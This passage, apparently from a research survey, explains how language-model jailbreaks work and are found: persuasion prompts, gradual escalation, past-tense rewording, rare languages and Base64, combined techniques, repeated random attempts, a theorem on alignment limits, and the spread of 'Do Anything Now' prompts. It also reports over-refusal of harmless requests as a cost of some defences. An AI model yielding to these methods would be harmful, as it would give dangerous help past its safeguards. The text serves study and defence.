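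*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), a larger follow-up by the same team, tested three newer reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The team asked the models how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a neutral one of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance and prompt, or 126,000 in total. Another model rated the answers, and two people checked a sample of the ratings.

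| Principle | Neutral prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a smaller request comes first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (the asker belongs to the same group) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (the asker has done a favour) | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

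Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, since the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt. Even in the neutral column, compliance ranges from 19% to 57% for the same models and substances, a wider gap than persuasion produced on average. The setting of a request can matter more than the pressure a user adds.

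The newer models seem to resist pressure better. The average increase was 16 percentage points, compared with nearly 40 in the first study, and their written reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user was flattering them. However, the two studies used different requests, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The team also picked substances for which the models had refused only some of the time in a pilot, so the results show how pressure affects requests that the models already refuse inconsistently. Pressure might be much less effective on requests they always refuse.

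Commitment had the largest effect. The average increase for the other six principles was about 12 points. Commitment is also the only principle that needs two requests. The user first asks an easier, related question, then asks the real one after the model has answered. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft described a longer version called Crescendo, in which the user moves from a harmless question to a harmful one in small steps. By the last step, the conversation contains several compliant answers. These may act like the examples in many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model wrote them.

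Lu and colleagues measured how conversations move a model away from its assistant character even when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. Other AI models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant character, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. In a separate test, Qwen played a role in its first answer and then received an unrelated harmful question. The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant character, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

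This drift can reverse within a conversation. The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next answer would fall on the axis, and the model's previous position mattered less. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and Qwen's representations returned to the assistant's usual range. When Lu and colleagues reran the next harmful request several times, Qwen refused it in half of the runs. An attacker who escalates gradually probably has to use every message to push the model away from that range.

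### Changing the tense

A change as small as the verb tense can also turn a refusal into an answer. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned requests for instructions into questions about how people had done the same thing in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded 100 harmful requests up to 20 times each, and a request counted as a success if any version worked. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. The repeated tries inflate these figures, but the first rewording alone succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. With a different judge, GPT-4o's success rate over all 20 tries was 65% instead of 88%.

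Unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation, because the future tense worked less well. Its success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The second would be reasonable to learn from human text, since most people who ask how something happened don't plan to repeat it.

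OpenAI's first reasoning models had the same weakness. Success rates reached 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, although many of the answers were too general to be much use to an attacker. The summaries of their reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, followed by a decision to answer because the question was historical. As with the persona prompts in *HARC*, the context outweighed the possible harm that the model had detected.

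### Unfamiliar languages and encodings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that translating harmful requests into "low-resource" languages, which have little text available for training, could get GPT-4 to answer requests it would refuse in English. They translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and translated GPT-4's answers back. Translation doesn't change the speaker, the purpose or the harm, so a model that understands both English and Zulu should refuse in both.

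| Input to GPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English | 1% |
| Zulu | 53% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% |
| Hmong | 29% |
| Guarani | 16% |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 79% |
| Any of four high-resource languages | 11% |
| Popular persona prompt, in English | 56% |
| Base64 encoding | 0.2% |

Yong and colleagues counted any answer that engaged with the request as a success, and they noticed that the persona prompt produced more detailed answers than translation did. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic figure, they got mostly vacuous replies. Low refusal rates in a language can therefore exaggerate how much help an attacker would get.

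More recent models still refuse less in these languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, but between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. The test had only 14 prompts, so each one counts for about seven percentage points. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger test, with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. Native speakers checked the scenarios, each of which had both safe and unsafe prompts. When models failed to help with the unsafe prompts, it was often because their command of the language was too poor rather than because they refused. This protection should disappear as models learn the languages better.

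The usual explanation is mismatched generalisation, but this leaves open whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it and doesn't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) examined this question in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using three small open-weight models and 23 languages. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, Gemma 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 70.3%, while Qwen 2.5 refused only 28.8% of harmful requests.

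They then computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and measured where low-resource requests fell along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore still distinguished the two, even in languages where they seldom refused. But harmful requests' scores had shifted downwards, so fewer reached the level at which the model normally refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals.

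Aziz and colleagues built their direction much as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction, so it may mix the two signals that Zhao and colleagues separated. Even if it does, the practical result holds. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language to calibrate a small classifier that determines when to add the direction and when to remove it. Without retraining the model, this widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

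Encodings such as Base64 take the same idea further, since hardly anyone converses in them. They also show how quickly a developer can fix a particular weakness. Base64 succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 in tests by Wei and colleagues, but on 0.2% in tests by Yong and colleagues, who suspected that OpenAI had trained the model against it. The two teams used different requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

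### Why developers keep models sensitive to context

A model that ignored context would be safer against most of these attacks and far less useful. A novelist may need convincing dialogue for a villain. A doctor may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and a security engineer has to understand an attack to stop it. Companies also rely on system prompts to specify what product a model is part of and whom it serves. Someone who asks a children's homework helper about sexual health should get a different answer from someone who asks a clinic's chatbot.

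Legitimate requests and attacks can have similar effects inside a model. Lu and colleagues sorted the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona, and these included requests for a particular literary voice, emotional confessions, and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. Their fix for this drift left general abilities intact on four tests, but none of the tests asked the model to write fiction, so we don't know whether the fix makes models less useful to novelists.

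Training a model to refuse harmful requests in one kind of context can also make it refuse harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of harmful requests, mixing these examples with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They then tested it on new harmful requests and on harmless ones about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
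|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack was easy to stop, but of the versions that stopped it completely, even the one that refused the fewest harmless requests refused about a fifth of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve this trade-off. More data would not solve the deeper problem that some requests deserve different answers in situations the model cannot tell apart.

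Suppose someone asks which common medicines are dangerous together, and in what amounts. They say they work in a hospital and a patient has swallowed an unknown mixture. If this is true, a refusal could delay treatment. But someone who wants to poison a relative can send the same message. The model receives the same text in both cases, so the developer can only choose how the model should respond to everyone who sends it.

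As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people ask the question and 500 of them mean harm. Of the 9,500 honest people, 950 mention a hospital job, and so do 5 of the 500 who mean harm. Only about 0.5% of people who mention a hospital job therefore mean harm, compared with 5% of all askers. If the developer thinks one harmful answer is as bad as 30 helpful answers are good, the model should answer if fewer than one asker in 31, or about 3.2%, means harm. It should then answer people who mention a hospital job and refuse people who give no context.

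Context like this helps a model tell people apart only while few attackers make the false claim. Once attackers learn that the claim gets answers, perhaps 250 of the 500 will make it. Then 250 of the 1,200 people who mention a hospital, or 21%, mean harm, and by the same rule the model should refuse all 1,200, including the 950 who are honest.

A hospital could get round this by limiting the chatbot to staff who log in, and saying so in the system prompt. An outsider would then have to get past the login, which is harder than typing a sentence. But the model still receives only text. Anyone with access through a developer's interface can write a system prompt containing the same claim, so the check has to happen outside the model.

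### One phenomenon or several

All of these exploits could work by moving the model away from the assistant character, though the evidence for this is much stronger for some kinds than for others. It is also true that each exploit changes the input and that the model's answer depends on the whole input, but this is a less useful explanation because it applies equally to a request for a recipe in French.

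Roles, examples and social situations fit this explanation well. Marks and colleagues describe research in which system prompts, examples in the input and further training all acted on the same internal directions for traits such as malice or flattery. The persuasion results also make sense if the model predicts how a person would react to a colleague or an expert. Historical questions fit less well, because they change the apparent purpose of the request and not the assistant's character, and a perfectly responsible assistant would discuss the history of a crime.

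Ciphers fit this explanation worst, because nothing about Base64 suggests a less scrupulous speaker, and an honest assistant who could read it would refuse a harmful request written in it. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar problem with adversarial suffixes. They doubt that a model treats a nonsense string as evidence of a more compliant assistant. They guess that the string exploits a fault in the underlying model, which then portrays the same character badly, as a drunk author might. They may be right, but then knowing the character would not have been enough to predict the exploit.

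The two kinds of exploit also succeed on different models. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 resisted persona prompts but not Base64. The version of GPT-4 tested by Yong and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. If both exploits relied on a single weakness, a model that resisted one should have resisted the other fairly well. *HARC* found different internal patterns for persona prompts and disguised code, which also suggests that they rely on different weaknesses.

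Low-resource languages seem to fall in between. Like a cipher, they change the form of a request and depend on what the model can read. But the harm signal that Aziz and colleagues measured was weakened but still present, and a small adjustment restored many of the refusals. Making the assistant character more stable would probably help most against roles, examples and persuasion. Rare languages and encodings need safety training or calibration that covers them directly.

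## Why there are so many exploits

Blocking one exploit usually leaves many others working. Attackers can combine known techniques into far more prompts than anyone could test. Because models answer partly at random, a prompt that fails at first may also work if an attacker keeps trying it. There is a theoretical argument that training alone cannot remove every exploit, though it gives little indication of how hard the remaining ones are to find.

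### Combining known techniques

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of how many combinations of techniques work on leading chatbots. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and sorted them by the part each plays in a prompt.

| Type of technique | Number | What it does |
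|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or document |
| Augmentation | 21 | adds context or pressure, such as a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it |
| Follow-up | 6 | sends a fixed second message after the model's first answer |

Each prompt in the test had one core strategy, any number of augmentations, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. If every combination were possible, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 of them, or about 6 billion. The 18 and the 7 include the option of using none. Some techniques don't fit together, but Timm and colleagues still counted more than 100 million valid combinations. Blocking 99% of 100 million prompts would leave a million. Each new augmentation compatible with the rest doubles the total, so the number of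 possible exploits grows much faster than the number of techniques.

Combinations can be stronger than their parts because different techniques exploit different weaknesses. In *HARC*, persona prompts suppressed the refusal signal, while disguised code also hid the harm. A prompt that does both leaves less to stop the model from complying. But adding more techniques does not always help. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation per prompt because models often cannot parse text that has been transformed several times. Some of the augmentations they tried had no effect or made success less likely.

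The same exploit can also be worded in many ways. Companies tend to patch the exact text of well-known exploits, but the underlying technique often still works in new words, so Timm and colleagues rewrote the prompts they found online.

The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random from this pool, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, and then on 24 others, dropping it from a domain if it succeeded on fewer than half. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

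| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's choices succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Both sets used all 23 core strategies about equally, so the expert's advantage came from knowing what to add to them and what to leave out.

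The expert and the random search tended to succeed most often on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weak points that random search already finds. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the expert had to use the same 67 techniques and could not reveal a weakness that none of them exposes. But the result shows that an attacker can find these weak points without any expertise.

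Three techniques consistently raised success rates on both weaker models and across domains. Another three helped only in some cases. Timm and colleagues left operational details out of the public report, so outsiders cannot tell why the first three were so widely effective.

The costs in the table are the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but must check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who screens combinations one by one and confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests. They estimated that this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges leave out biology,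 where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. All the estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows, because an answer counted as a success only if all three automatic judges passed it. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes. Neither the judges nor the human labellers checked whether the instructions would work in practice.

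### What a result of zero means

If 6.3% of combinations work on Grok 4.5, an attacker who picks them at random will need about 16 tries on average to find one that works (1 / 0.063). The chance of finding at least one in 50 tries is 96% (1 − 0.937⁵⁰). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average is about 56 tries, and the chance of finding at least one in 50 is 60%.

The zeros are harder to interpret. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out higher shares with 95% confidence but not lower ones. With 100 million combinations, a model could therefore pass the random test even if nearly 300,000 of them worked on it. The expert's 500 failures make a share that high unlikely, because expert selection raised the success rate more than tenfold on both weaker models. The companies behind Claude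 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have also spent more than a year building layers of safeguards around their models, so the zeros may be due as much to those safeguards as to the models' training.

A model without a known universal jailbreak can still give a harmful answer now and then. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons 1.4% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time from Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. In a public competition Gray Swan held that month, participants broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for a 50% chance of breaking the most resistant model and about 6 for the least resistant. Real success rates vary with the attacker's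 skill and the difficulty of the request, so these numbers only give a sense of scale.

FAR.AI's test also left out some of the strongest attacks. FAR.AI fixed every prompt in advance, including the follow-ups, whereas a determined attacker reads each refusal and adjusts. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard on The Cognitive Revolution, that the group deliberately did not run the hardest test it could.

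A model that resists fixed prompts can still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. In *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4. Attacks that ran over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. Three of Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern, so longer attacks are not always stronger.

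The test also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a newer index that measures how well refusals withstand common attack techniques and how often models answer harmless questions.

Progress between versions of a model can also be uneven. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The weakness in biology was evidently fixable, but fixing it did not protect the other domains.

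### Trying again until something works

Attackers do not need a clever technique if they can try often enough. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sends the result to a chatbot, and repeats until it gets a harmful answer or has made N attempts. The changes leave the request readable and do not disguise its purpose.

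The researchers tested the program on 159 requests. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered versions per request, the program succeeded on 41% of requests, and with 10,000 it succeeded on 78%. On GPT-4o, it reached 50% after 100 versions, at a total cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000. The researchers read every answer that their automatic judge flagged. However, they counted incomplete answers as successes if these contained relevant information. Both models date from 2024, and companies have strengthened their safeguards since.

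The more useful finding today is how success grows with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

−ln S = a × N^(−b)

Here S is the share of requests on which the program succeeds within N attempts, a measures how resistant the model is at the start, and b measures how quickly that resistance falls. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that a is about 3.2 and b about 0.28. With these values, the formula gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −ln S by nearly half, so success keeps rising but more and more slowly. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

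*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this slow rise to differences in difficulty between requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added, as expected if each attempt has a fixed chance of success. The average success rate over many requests rises much more slowly because a few of them almost never succeed.

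Suppose a test has three requests, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

| Attempts | 10% request | 1% request | 0.1% request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

By 100 attempts, the easiest request has almost certainly succeeded, so the remaining gains come from the two harder ones. A test with many more requests, including some very hard ones, produces a smoother curve that keeps rising over more attempts.

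Two models can have the same attack success rate on one attempt but very different rates after many. If one model answers every harmful request 1% of the time, and another always answers 1% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, both have a 1% success rate on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, the first has answered about 63% of the requests at least once, and the second still only 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown quantity that varies from request to request.

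More recent work disputes the exact shape of the curve. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that b is not constant but drifts as attempts accumulate. In this model, an answer is harmful only if it gets over two barriers, and the chance of that is:

p = e^(−α − η/T)

The first barrier, α, depends on the request. The second, η, depends on the random change, and T is the temperature, a setting for how randomly the chatbot picks its words. If α is 2 and T is 1, a change with an η of 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time, while one with an η of 0.5 succeeds 8% of the time. Random search works because it eventually finds a change with a low η.

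Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 random changes and predicted the outcome of 10,000 changes on open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal numbers instead of altering the text, so it is unclear how well the results apply to hosted chatbots. But if the theory is right, failures become rare somewhat faster than a fixed power law predicts. That would fit the 2024 results, where the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

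Some of the variation comes from the chatbot's random choice of words and some from changes to the input, which seem to matter more. Over 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the same request repeated unchanged, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the choice of words, lowered success by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a figure for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, since sending one prompt 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to a single attempt.

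Many of the exploits that such a program finds work partly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had succeeded, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time. They also found no pattern that distinguished successful changes from unsuccessful ones. A random change can make a harmful answer more likely without making it the most likely answer, so a list of prompts that worked once overstates how many reliable jailbreaks exist.

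Repetition works much better when an attacker starts with a technique that already weakens refusals. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching a 74% success rate with the random changes alone took about 6,000 attempts per request. Adding many-shot jailbreaking reduced that to 274. A single try with the many-shot prompt alone had succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, so a technique that rarely works by itself can still reduce the number of attempts needed by thousands.

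Repeating a harmful request without a jailbreak rarely works against current flagship models, at least over a few tries. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times this way. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Gemini had 18 universal jailbreaks in the random test, so even a model that almost never answers plain requests can have many exploits.

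### Whether training can remove every exploit

The success of repeated attempts suggests that safety training makes harmful answers rare but not impossible. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to explain their own results with plain requests. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result. Under certain assumptions, for any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated, there is a prompt that can bring it out.

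They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities from the bad and the good source, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. (This α is unrelated to the barrier in Biroli's formula.) Safety training makes α small, but a prompt then changes the weights. Text that the bad source is more likely than the good one to produce makes the bad source a better explanation of the conversation so far, and the model's next words come increasingly from it. Shanahan and colleagues similarly describe how a conversation makes some characters more plausible than others.

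The theorem needs two further assumptions. The bad source must behave badly after any prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the good source, however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Qi and colleagues used to compare trained and untrained models, and require it to exceed some number β for each new sentence. A prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, is then enough:

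length = (1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad source's, with behaviour scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million and β is 2. Each well-chosen sentence then multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. After seven sentences the two sources are roughly level, and after ten the bad one has more than 99% of the weight. If better training improves the model's normal behaviour a thousandfold, by cutting the initial weight to one in a billion, the attacker needs only three or four more sentences.

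Some common precautions have a limited effect for the same reason. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, but the extra length is only proportional to the length of the system prompt. If the developer generates n answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term of ln n, so choosing among 100 answers adds about two sentences to the attacker's prompt in the example. Conversations are harder for the attacker because each refusal becomes part of the text and strengthens the good source.

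Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They retrained a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad source, which nobody can extract from a real model. They estimated that about three sentences of text from this copy would make the original model disagreeable, and the observed shift came at a similar length. The default system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. But the behaviours they studied were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which almost any model can express. Giving accurate instructions for a weapon also requires knowledge, and the experiment does not show that that knowledge is as easy to bring out.

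Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in its pretrained version. This hints that safety training could make bad behaviour easier to trigger with a prompt, even while making it far rarer in normal use. If training cuts α from one in a hundred to one in a million but raises β from 0.4 to 2, the number of sentences needed to bring the two sources level falls from about 12 to 7. They present this side effect as a conjecture, and they measured only one family of models.

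### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if part of the model consistently behaves in the unwanted way and stays distinguishable from the rest. This is more restrictive than the phrase "any behaviour with nonzero probability" suggests. Language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, including a correct recipe that the model has never seen and would produce only by chance. The theorem doesn't imply that a prompt can reliably bring out that recipe, because no part of the model has learned it. Wolf and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how well real models can be described as separate components.

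The theorem also proves only that a prompt exists, not how hard it is to find. Its formula gives the prompt's length, but there are far too many possible ten-sentence prompts to search through. In the experiment, Wolf and colleagues used a retrained copy of the model to generate suitable text. Anyone can make such a copy of an open-weight model, but someone attacking a hosted chatbot would have to rely on a substitute or on trial and error. Wolf and colleagues point out that their retrained copy worked despite being only an approximation, so finding a prompt may be easier than the number of possibilities suggests, though the theorem does not show whether it is.

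Finally, the theorem describes a model with fixed parameters and no surrounding safeguards. A company can place a classifier between the model and the user, cap the length of prompts, or suspend an account after repeated attempts. If the classifier blocks a harmful answer, the exploit that produced it fails. Classifiers make mistakes too, so a complete system may still have exploits, but the attacker has to defeat several safeguards with the same text. The theorem gives no estimate of how difficult that is. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on prompt length could help in theory, and they recommend methods that control the model while it generates its answer.

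*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed many training methods but have largely neglected their limits. The paper studies how far any method could improve a given base model, which is a separate question from whether some prompt can undo the improvement.

For now, measuring how hard exploits are to find is more informative than proving that they exist. The theorem applies to both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 if its assumptions hold for current chatbots, but FAR.AI found one universal jailbreak for every $58 it spent on Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. Davies reports that AISI's testers still succeed against every leading model, but that dedicated engineering by the developers has made this much harder over time.

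## How people find exploits

Most people who look for jailbreaks have only a chat window, unlike FAR.AI's testers, who had a library of techniques and software to combine them. They write in ordinary language, see the result within seconds and can easily try again. When a prompt works, they can post it online for anyone to paste into the same chatbot.

### Trial and error in plain language

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, conducted in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Inie later told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that traditional cybersecurity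 experts had very little advantage.

Most interviewees looked for exploits in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some were also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses. Apart from the professional red-teamers, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and few kept organised records. One compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete".

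People looking for exploits usually tried a prompt, read the answer and changed the prompt. They also regenerated answers, opened a new conversation when the old one was no longer going the way they wanted, or asked the model for suggestions. Inie and colleagues catalogued 35 techniques and grouped them into 12 strategies. A few techniques, such as encoding text, require some knowledge of computers. Many others resemble ways of persuading people, such as claiming authority or starting with a small request.

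Inie and colleagues looked for people already known for their results, so these interviews show how practised people work but can't show how often an ordinary person succeeds.

### Beginners and experts

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story. Half were "novices", who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and half were "experts", who rated theirs at 6 or more. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone worked alone, without seeing any example jailbreaks, and could try as often as they liked. Annotators scored each of GPT-3.5's answers 0 if it was a refusal, 1 if it contained no useful information, 2 if it was general and 3 if it was detailed.

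Thirty-nine of the 46 novices began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. GPT-3.5 refused all of these requests. Many novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. Participants did better once they gave the model a respectable reason for the request or a role to play.

The experts got more detailed answers and succeeded in more ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Still, many people with little knowledge of jailbreaking succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), although the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

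The task was also fairly easy. Writing a fake news story takes no specialist knowledge, and anyone can tell whether the model has produced one. But someone who asks how to make a poison may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks less well than today's leading models do, so the study is better evidence about how people search than about how often they would succeed now.

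### Why people keep having the same ideas

The novices in Yu and colleagues' study reinvented several strategies already circulating online. They also produced more varied prompts than the experts, 41 of whom imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing the same character names. One group of novices found a variation the researchers had not seen before, presenting the harmful request as a way to protect someone. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

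People most likely find exploits by drawing on what they know about other people. Most adults have some idea of how to persuade someone who is reluctant to help, and chatbots learned from text in which such persuasion often works. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wrote prompts as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who could not ask questions. Such intuitions are a reasonable guide to a system trained on human writing, though they would be useless against a phone's operating system.

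People keep returning to some ideas, such as gradual escalation. Some of those interviewees were already using it around the start of 2023. A participant in the fake-news study later suggested it in a survey, but when Yu and colleagues tried it, the model began refusing partway through. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers described Crescendo, a version that worked. An idea that fails for one person may therefore still work for someone else.

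People also copy each other, so not every repeated exploit is a separate discovery. Many interviewees took ideas from Twitter and group chats. The novices are better evidence of independent invention because they worked alone and saw no examples. However, all had used ChatGPT before, and some may have already come across a famous jailbreak.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The most famous of these jailbreaks is the "Do Anything Now" persona, or DAN. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how DAN and other jailbreaks spread over a year. They collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

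At least 803 accounts posted a jailbreak, and 79% of them did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific user shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and soon adapted them to newer models.

Shen and colleagues then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts each, on average. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapt the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear. But their tests support this only weakly. Prompts from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller families. Luck and timing probably also affect which prompts become famous.

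New families of exploits usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. One took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly in case it might be detected.

OpenAI did eventually respond. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the large families on three versions of GPT-3.5 released in 2023.

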